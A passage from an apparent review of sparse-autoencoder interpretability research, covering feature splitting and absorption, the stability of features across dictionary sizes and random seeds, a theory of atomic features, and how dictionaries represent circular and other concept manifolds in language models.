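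Matryoshka training can also cause hedging. The smallest dictionary has few features, so they mix in concepts that only the larger dictionaries can represent separately. Chanin and colleagues reduced this by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training on several tests, but did not eliminate hedging or absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to scoring sparsity on each input separately. It adds a penalty for inconsistent choices of feature across a batch of inputs, and reports less of both problems without worse reconstruction.

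### Which groups each method can find

Splitting and absorption change both of the signals that researchers use to group features. The base64 directions show how:

| Pair of features | Cosine | Fire on the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Parent p and a child c₁ that adds only what p lacks | 0 | Whenever the child fires |
| Split siblings p + c₁ and p + c₂ | 0.5 | Never |
| Parent p and a child p + c₁ that has absorbed it | 0.71 | Never |

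Clustering by direction can find the split siblings, which fits the tight base64 cluster in the early maps. Clustering by co-occurrence on the same token can miss them. If two siblings each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their phi is −0.01, almost the same as for unrelated features. The spanning-tree search for families can also miss them, because it relies on a parent that still fires where its children do.

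A longer window helps in some cases. Letters and digits in a base64 string often fall within the same 256-token block, so their features will co-occur there. But features for "the" in machine learning and "the" in topology mostly fire in different documents, so even a long window will tend to separate them.

The absorbed cases in Gemma are harder to find than the last row of the table suggests. The "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, because it mostly represents the word itself. Two such features for different S words, with nothing else in common, would have a cosine of about 0.014, no higher than a random pair. They would not fire on the same token either, so both kinds of clustering would miss the connection. Chanin and colleagues found it only because they already knew which concept to look for.

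## Do features become stable in a large enough dictionary?

A group of features can be part of a language model only if it appears in different dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary contains a parent feature for marriage with children for divorce and engagement, and another, trained on the same activations from a different random start, contains none of them. The family would then be a product of one training run. Splitting adds to this worry because features change as the dictionary grows. But Bricken and colleagues conjectured that if language models contain atomic features, large enough dictionaries might settle on them. Most of the early evidence went against this, and the strongest case for it dates only from October 2026.

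### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues argued that a true list of a model's units must be unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. They tested completeness with stitching, a way of moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They applied it to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two from Gemma Scope.

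Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They call a feature novel if adding it reduces the error, because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction feature, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2, features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it. In Gemma the threshold was 0.4, so a cosine of 0.5 suggests a novel feature in GPT-2 but a reconstruction feature in Gemma.

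By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

A reconstruction feature from the larger dictionary has to replace one or more features in the smaller one. The researchers linked features across the two dictionaries wherever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. By adding novel features and swapping groups, they moved gradually from 768 features to 12,288. The swaps almost always reduced the number of features firing on each token.

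Novel features show that small dictionaries are incomplete, as expected if the model has more units than a small dictionary can hold. The connected groups are a bigger problem for the idea that features are atomic, because some features in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one.

### Features made of other features

Leask and colleagues explain these groups with their example of three colours and three shapes, which a dictionary can describe with six features, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each coloured shape. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1. The direction for "blue square" then has a cosine of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, stitching links each of the nine coloured shapes to one colour and one shape, so all 15 features form one connected group. Replacing the six features with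 the nine makes the description sparser, but the nine are compositions of the six and add no new information about colours or shapes.

The researchers looked for compositions in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder rewrites each feature's direction as a sum of a few simpler directions. It had 2,304 units for the 49,152 features of a GPT-2 dictionary, and used about four units per feature. The direction for Einstein broke down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The units closely resembled the features of a 3,072-feature dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that features in large dictionaries often combine features from small ones.

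The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. By chance, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance in another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Some of the unexplained 45% may be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the units make sense. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's units and asked it to pick out the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The wrong candidates were random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough.

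These experiments show that many features share parts. They are weaker evidence that the model uses those parts, because a meta-autoencoder, like an ordinary autoencoder, is trained to find a compact description.

### Changing only the random seed

An even simpler test keeps the dictionary size fixed and changes only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features,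 while two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. These features were harder to describe on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words.

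Stability depends heavily on the training settings. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features fire, and rose when they trained for longer. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used the penalty, found that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured stability more finely by training 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable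 share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of firing features on a layer of Pythia-70m. The table compares the results, although the definitions of a stable feature differ.

| Source | Model | Features in dictionary | Firing per token | Stable features |
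|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 32 | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 80 | 50% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 256 | 3% |

The collapse in the last row probably occurs because the dictionary describes each activation, which has only 512 numbers, as a sum of 256 features, and that is hardly sparse. Almost 80% of that dictionary's features rarely or never fired.

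Stability also doesn't measure a dictionary's quality. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable in an L1 dictionary with about 62 features firing. That dictionary explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK dictionary with 64 features firing explained 89%.

Stability depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, so a sensible description is much weaker evidence of learned structure than a match across seeds.

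The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all its dictionaries started from the same random seed, so agreement between them may overstate how stable their features are. Repeating the lobe tests with another Gemma Scope dictionary would show whether the results depend on the sparsity setting, but not whether they depend on the seed.

### Groups that recur when their members do not

A group of features could be more stable than its members. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, so each run learns a different set, although the plane itself recurs.

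Something similar happens in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main directions of this region also fit the unstable features of other runs well. Part of this fit is expected by chance, because a random region of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way. A continuous quantity such as the date could cause the same instability, since there is no single correct way to divide it into features.

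Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Removing stable features did much more damage, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

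Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary are more likely to recur, the opposite of what they had expected. When a stable feature is compared with an unstable one, the stable feature has the higher average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours 82% of the time, but the higher firing frequency only 61% of the time. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not. This suggests that the matches aren't simply a result of crowded features being easier to match.

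This is encouraging for clusters found by direction, whose members should be among the more repeatable features. But a repeatable feature may not be atomic. In the example of colours and shapes, every training run of the larger dictionary could produce the same nine compositions.

### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that features vary between dictionaries but argue that atoms can exist all the same. Their postulate is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation has the form

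f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where a₁ to a_M are the directions of the atoms. The strengths z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable. If A is the matrix of directions, some constant γ above zero must satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The difference between two lists of K strengths is such a list, so no two of them can produce the same activation.

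From this, Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness result, assuming that every combination of K atoms occurs with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, no dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K features firing, and any dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. The only dictionary of M features that never uses more than K is the atoms themselves.

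The example of the nine coloured shapes breaks the theorem's conditions, because blue and square always appear at the same strength and blue never appears with red. Only under these restrictions can one feature describe what would otherwise take two, one for colour and one for shape. If some squares were pale blue and others vivid blue, a single "blue square" direction would no longer fit them all. How much compositions threaten stability therefore depends on how freely concepts vary in real text, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also does not rule out redundant features in dictionaries larger than M.

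Real dictionaries are probably smaller than M and leave some error. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is present, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary of m features, with K allowed to fire and an error within a fixed factor of the best possible, recovers every atom for which

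pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so common atoms still meet the condition and rarer ones begin to meet it too.

Peng and colleagues explain why this works with an example. Someone who usually sees trees beside sidewalks could save space by using one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for trees and sidewalks. The proof requires that, for any two atoms, each appears reasonably often without the other. A further theorem covers parents that are always present with their children, but it guarantees only that some features fire in the right places, not that they have the right directions.

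The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m, the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 64 atoms times an unknown constant. In simulations with known atoms and the correct K, dictionaries did far better than this guarantee. At one typical setting, 92% to 99% of features had a match with a similar firing pattern in every larger dictionary.

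Peng and colleagues' theory appears to clash with Dorrell's argument that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", but the two make different assumptions about how training enforces sparsity. Dorrell assumes a penalty on total firing strength, which merging a parent and child always reduces. Peng and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how many features fire. Once that limit leaves room for both parent and child, merging them has no sparsity benefit, and it adds reconstruction error if their strengths vary separately.

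### Testing the theory on embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They increased the number of features that fire at once from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the two largest.

The first prediction is that many features will have a match in every larger dictionary. The table shows the share of directions that did, counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. It also shows the results when the researchers let 128 features fire in the smaller dictionary, and the share that matched a dictionary of the same size trained with a new seed.

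| Features in dictionary | Persist, Gemini | Persist, Nemotron | Persist with 128 firing, Gemini | Persist with 128 firing, Nemotron | Match with new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted in all five larger ones. In Gemini, the number of persistent directions grew from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 down the table, as the recovery principle predicts. But the number that did not persist also grew, from 209 to 16,887, even though directions in the largest of these dictionaries had to match only two others. Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

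The seed results are close to those of Paulo and Belrose. At 32,768 features, 54.5% of the directions in Gemini recurred with a new seed, as did 42% of the features in Pythia, where the matching rule was stricter. The two papers differ more on what the recurring features are than on how many recur.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections and found that 26% to 59% of directions matched between pairs. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. However, only two of the ten pairs of collections had no datasets in common. In a more demanding comparison, between the two embedding models, the largest dictionaries had about 11,000 features with closely matching firing patterns, or 8% of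 each dictionary.

### The parent that came back

The third prediction is that large dictionaries contain both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested three known hierarchies: first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, continents and countries, and biological species. For each category, they looked for the feature that best identified it. On average, these features were most accurate in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features, for both parent and child categories.

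Some parent features disappeared and then returned. The table tracks Gemini's best feature for words beginning with "a" and shows the share of those words it detected.

| Features in dictionary | Firing per text | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

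At 2,048 features, most of those words activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead of the general one. At 131,072, the general feature reappeared alongside the specific ones.

We cannot tell from the table alone whether the parent returned because the dictionary was larger, since the largest dictionary also had four times as many features firing. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 features to fire in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on how many features can fire. This is reasonable and fits the base64 example, where dropping the parent left fewer features firing. If so, a larger dictionary with the same tight limit might never recover the parent.

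The limit also matters for grouping features. Among Gemini's features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. Peng and colleagues suggest that many clusters of directions, including the neighbourhood around the Golden Gate Bridge, consist of features that all contain the same atom and would separate in a large enough dictionary. They have not tested the Golden Gate Bridge prediction on Claude. Families defined by firing should remain. In Gemini's largest dictionary, they found 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

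### How much do the tests settle?

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for deciding that two features are the same. In the base64 example, a parent and a child that had absorbed it had a cosine of 0.71, so the test could count a split as a feature that persisted. Correlating firing patterns makes this mistake less likely. If a child fires on a third of its parent's inputs, always at the same strength, their correlation is only about 0.58. By this measure, with a threshold of 0.7, 60% of Gemini's features and 66% of Nemotron's persisted from the dictionary of 4,096. These figures are more convincing than the cosine ones, but they are well below the 92% or more in the simulations, even though the simulations used a stricter threshold of 0.8. Real embeddings therefore seem to be less tidy than the theory assumes.

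The choice of model is a bigger limitation, because an embedding summarises a finished text, whereas a language model's activations also encode grammar and position and help predict the next token. The evidence against stability comes from those activations, though mostly in small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Peng and colleagues suggest language model activations as a natural next test.

Letting more features fire brought parents back in the embeddings but reduced agreement between seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia. It also reduced persistence in most of Peng and colleagues' comparisons. Both effects make sense if dictionaries can have too few or too many active features, as they did in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*. The tests so far make a stable core of common features likely, but they do not show that the core consists of atoms. They also give little reason to trust a group made up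 mostly of rare features unless it reappears when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

### Does the number of features level off?

If a network has a limited number of atoms, the number of features in use should stop growing once the dictionary has room for them all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks had learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 features, or half to 16 times the number of neurons.

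Instead of counting every feature equally, the researchers calculated an effective number:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total firing strength. Four equally used features give F = 4. If one of them splits evenly in two, F rises to about 4.8. A feature that hardly ever fires adds almost nothing to F.

With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F rose across the whole range of dictionary sizes, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to features splitting into spurious parts. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

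The plateau shows that a larger dictionary does not always produce more features, at least in a network with a simple task. But the number of features could stay steady while the features themselves change with dictionary size. Ordinary dictionaries may behave differently, because these autoencoders used the same weights for encoder and decoder, which rules out the form of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. Whether F levelled off also depended on the sparsity penalty. The features multiplied when the penalty was too weak, whereas in the embeddings, parent features disappeared when it was too strong.

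## Can a group of features stand for one continuous quantity?

A language model may represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature or colour, as a manifold, which is a curved set of activations with only a few dimensions. The months of the year, for example, may form a circle. A dictionary then has to divide the manifold among several features, none of which makes complete sense alone. This division may also be one reason features change from one training run to the next.

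### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for representations that need more than one dimension. Their definition excludes any that can be split into separate features. Latitude and longitude are excluded because they vary roughly independently, and dog breeds would be excluded if each breed had its own direction and no dog belonged to two breeds. A circle qualifies because, however the axes are turned, a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

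A dictionary could describe a circle with two features that fire together, but sparsity favours many features spread around it, with only a few firing at once. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained small autoencoders on artificial circles. Neighbouring features on a circle have similar directions, so clustering by decoder cosine similarity should group them. The researchers rebuilt the model's activations from each cluster's features alone, ignoring inputs on which none of them fired, and plotted the result along its main axes of variation.

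Researchers used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. Three groups each formed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours if the cosine similarity was at least 0.5, and found circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January. Such cases were rare. They inspected roughly 2,000 of the 2,700 groups in Mistral and found no other clear example. They do not know whether models contain few such representations or their method misses them.

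To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then found the plane in which the activations for the day's name formed a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

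The circle found by clustering features in layer 8 of Mistral also worked. It gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 logits over the old one, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. (Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities.) This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a circle. Plots of GPT-2 also show circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly.

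The test shows that the model uses the plane to identify the day named in the question, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. In later work on Llama, Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

### A ring or seven points?

A circle of days represents a continuous quantity only if the points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

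Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that they mean little. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction that separates early times from late ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the circle.

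Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. In web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words. When they moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This last result is the weakest because part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days.

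Days are discrete, so temperature or colour may behave differently. But the result is a reason for caution about how researchers find manifolds. They usually average the activations for a few known values and draw a smooth curve through the averages, so the curve will be smooth whether or not the model uses the points in between.

### Groups that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features by when they fired instead of by their direction, using dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of features by the Jaccard similarity of the sets of tokens on which they fired. They then raised the threshold for linking two features until no connected group had more than 200 members.

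One group in layer 12 of Gemma fires on "of" in expressions of quantity. It contains a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", which together seem to represent a matter of degree. When both fire, the text usually describes a quantity in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. Five features in GPT-2 fire on different uses of "how". One responds to degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", and another to questions, as in "How did you guys meet?" Both fire on fragments such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such overlaps could measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. This is plausible, but they relied on firing patterns and didn't test what happens when the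 features' strengths change.

Some features are easy to misread on their own. In layer 0 of GPT-2, seven features each fire on one day of the week, and an eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday. When Clarke and colleagues examined the whole group, they found that the eighth feature fires alongside any of the others when there is no space before the day's name.

These groups were exceptions, and most of their features still made sense on their own. Across seven GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features, joint firing became rarer and the groups smaller as the dictionary grew. Gemma's dictionaries showed the same trend, and their groups were also smaller when fewer features fired per token. Co-occurrence therefore matters most in small dictionaries, perhaps because larger ones have a separate feature for each combination. The number of features left without a group also depends on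 the threshold, which Clarke and colleagues chose to limit the size of the largest group.

Their method cannot link features that divide a quantity between them and never fire together. In layer 0 of Gemma, for example, it found a group for the number words from "two" to "ten", but the feature for "one" was missing because it rarely fires with the others.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of how a dictionary can represent a manifold. It treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold present. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a straight line from the origin.

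A circle of radius 1 illustrates the possibilities. Its points are (cos a, sin a), where a is the angle.

| Arrangement | Features | Firing at each point | Which features fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Both, almost everywhere |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | None |
| Dilution | 12 | 5 | Near neighbours only |

In **capture**, a small fixed group of features fires all along the manifold, and only their strengths change. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can capture the unit circle if the decoder offset is (−1, −1). At angle a, their strengths are 1 + cos a and 1 + sin a, which are never negative, and the reconstruction is exact. But the offset applies to every token, so both features would have to fire at strength 1 to cancel it even on tokens unrelated to the circle.

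In **tiling**, each feature covers part of the manifold. The simplest form is shattering, in which the parts hardly overlap. If four features are evenly spaced around the circle and only the nearest one fires, the average squared error is 0.18. With twelve features it is 0.02, so a large dictionary can reconstruct the circle well with one feature at a time.

**Dilution** is tiling with heavy overlap. If each of the twelve features fires within 75 degrees of its own direction, five fire at every point on the circle. The circle needs only two dimensions, so most of this activity is redundant, and no small group of features accounts for all of it.

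Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under demanding conditions. The dictionary must already contain a suitable small group, and for a circle, no two features may have a cosine of 1/3 or more. A dictionary with near-duplicates violates the second condition. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder rather than a trained one.

### Grouping features that avoid one another

Capture and shattering leave opposite traces in the firing records, since the features in a group either nearly always fire together or almost never do. To detect both, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets that can each point up or down. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firings is proportional to

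exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between features i and j. If every other feature stays the same, the odds that i fires are exp(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j fires as when it does not. A positive coupling means that the two tend to fire together, a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, and zero means that neither says anything about the other once the rest are known.

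The earlier example of an astronomy parent with two children shows how coupling differs from ordinary correlation. The children fire together more often than chance overall, but less often than chance among the abstracts where their parent fires. Their phi is therefore slightly positive (0.04), while their coupling is negative (about −0.17). The negative coupling describes mutual exclusion in the firing records and doesn't necessarily mean that either feature suppresses the other.

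Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings and then run the Louvain algorithm on their absolute values, so strong negative couplings group features together just as strong positive ones do. The signs indicate how the group represents its manifold. They are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution.

Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare features. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 5,000, they should fire together about once in 25 million tokens, so never seeing them together in ten million would tell us almost nothing. The evidence is much better if a third feature fires on the whole manifold, as the parent does in the astronomy example, because the model can then estimate their coupling from tokens where either could have fired.

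### A test with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 48 manifolds: six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 features, with 3 to 25 firing at once.

To measure capture, they picked about as many features as the manifold has dimensions, removed the others, and checked how much of the manifold's contribution remained. The score was highest when about four features fired. With fewer, single features served several unrelated manifolds, and with many more, capture was diluted. The peak at four is surprising because each input contains four manifolds, which leaves an average of one feature per manifold, and capturing a circle takes two. The score therefore shows that a few directions can rebuild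 much of a shape, but not that the same features fire all along it.

Even without capture, the groups found from the Ising couplings matched the true manifolds, and the features in each group rebuilt the right kind of shape. The pattern was clearest when roughly 8 to 16 features fired, and was weaker or more fragmented outside that range. However, the manifolds in this test appeared independently of one another, which makes the task easier than in real text, where concepts are correlated.

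### What happens in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote or collected texts in which one quantity varied, such as colour, temperature, age or the year. The activations formed lines, curves and other simple shapes. When they moved an activation step by step between the averages for neighbouring values, the model's choice of words changed smoothly, for example from one colour name to the next. This supports the idea that the model uses these shapes, although Gupta and colleagues found that such smooth changes can depend on intervening at a late layer.

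They then trained dictionaries of five designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and found no compact capture. On average, adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it needed. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution. Individual features covered overlapping stretches of a manifold, and their strengths rose and fell smoothly along it. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so the latter fired on one year in every ten.

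This helps explain some of the instability between dictionaries. The features' directions matched poorly across dictionaries, but the dictionaries' firing patterns matched well on inputs from a single manifold. If researchers can find the group, it may be a better unit than the individual feature for a continuous quantity, as for the crowded plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data.

### Five ways of scoring a pair

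Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores for finding such groups: decoder cosine, the conditional probability of firing, the Pearson correlation of firing strengths, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. Ising couplings and conditional probabilities separated the groups most clearly. Decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not recover them, and the researchers do not say whether pointwise mutual information did.

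The comparison used only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three features for each, so 9 of the 36 pairs belonged together. There are 280 ways to divide nine features into three groups of three, so a clean result is unlikely to be luck, but three manifolds are too few to rank the methods in general. The researchers had also used labelled data to choose the nine features. The test therefore shows which scores can be used to recognise a known group, which is much easier than finding one among 33,000 features.

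The failure of decoder cosine also seems to conflict with the circles that Engels and colleagues found with it. The difference may lie in how each study used the scores. Suppose seven day features are evenly spaced on a circle and have nothing else in common. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, above the 0.5 threshold that Engels and colleagues used in Mistral, so their method would link each day to the next around the circle. This chaining is usually a weakness, but here it finds the right group. If a test includes only Monday, Wednesday and Friday, their cosines are −0.22 or lower, so the method would link none of them. Cosine can therefore recover a densely covered circle, but it is unreliable when features are missing or far apart.

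Conditional probability can reveal a group only if its members sometimes fire together, so its success suggests that the features overlap. It would have failed if Llama's dictionaries had shattered these manifolds completely.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method, without labels, to a whole dictionary. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call such recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to several things at once and blur the couplings. They describe the method as a workaround until someone designs a dictionary to find manifolds directly.

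### Why this is compatible with the lobes

Li and colleagues found that features in the same lobe tend to point in similar directions, whereas here direction is a poor guide to which features belong together. Both can be true. Features for Monday and Friday will often fire in the same block of 256 tokens, so they could easily belong to the same lobe even if they never fire on the same token.

The features in a lobe also need to resemble each other only slightly. Suppose every day feature has a component of 0.24 along a direction shared by its whole lobe, as in the earlier hedging example, and the rest of its direction lies on the circle. Monday and Friday would point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.79, yet a classifier could still place both in the right lobe.

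### Each design presupposes a geometry

How a dictionary divides a manifold also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every design is based on an assumption about how concepts are arranged, and misses concepts that are arranged differently.

A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, the variant used in Gemma Scope, which sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. For example, a ReLU feature for Tuesday on the circle of days, with an encoder offset of −0.9, fires within 26 degrees of Tuesday when the activation has length 1, which covers just Tuesday's share of the circle. If the activation is twice as long, the feature fires within 63 degrees and responds to Monday and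 Wednesday too. Lengths do vary in practice. Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre when a sentence was evenly split between two days.

TopK avoids this problem because features compete, and making the activation longer does not change which ones are selected. It assumes instead that concepts lie at different angles and, because k is fixed, that every concept needs the same number of features.

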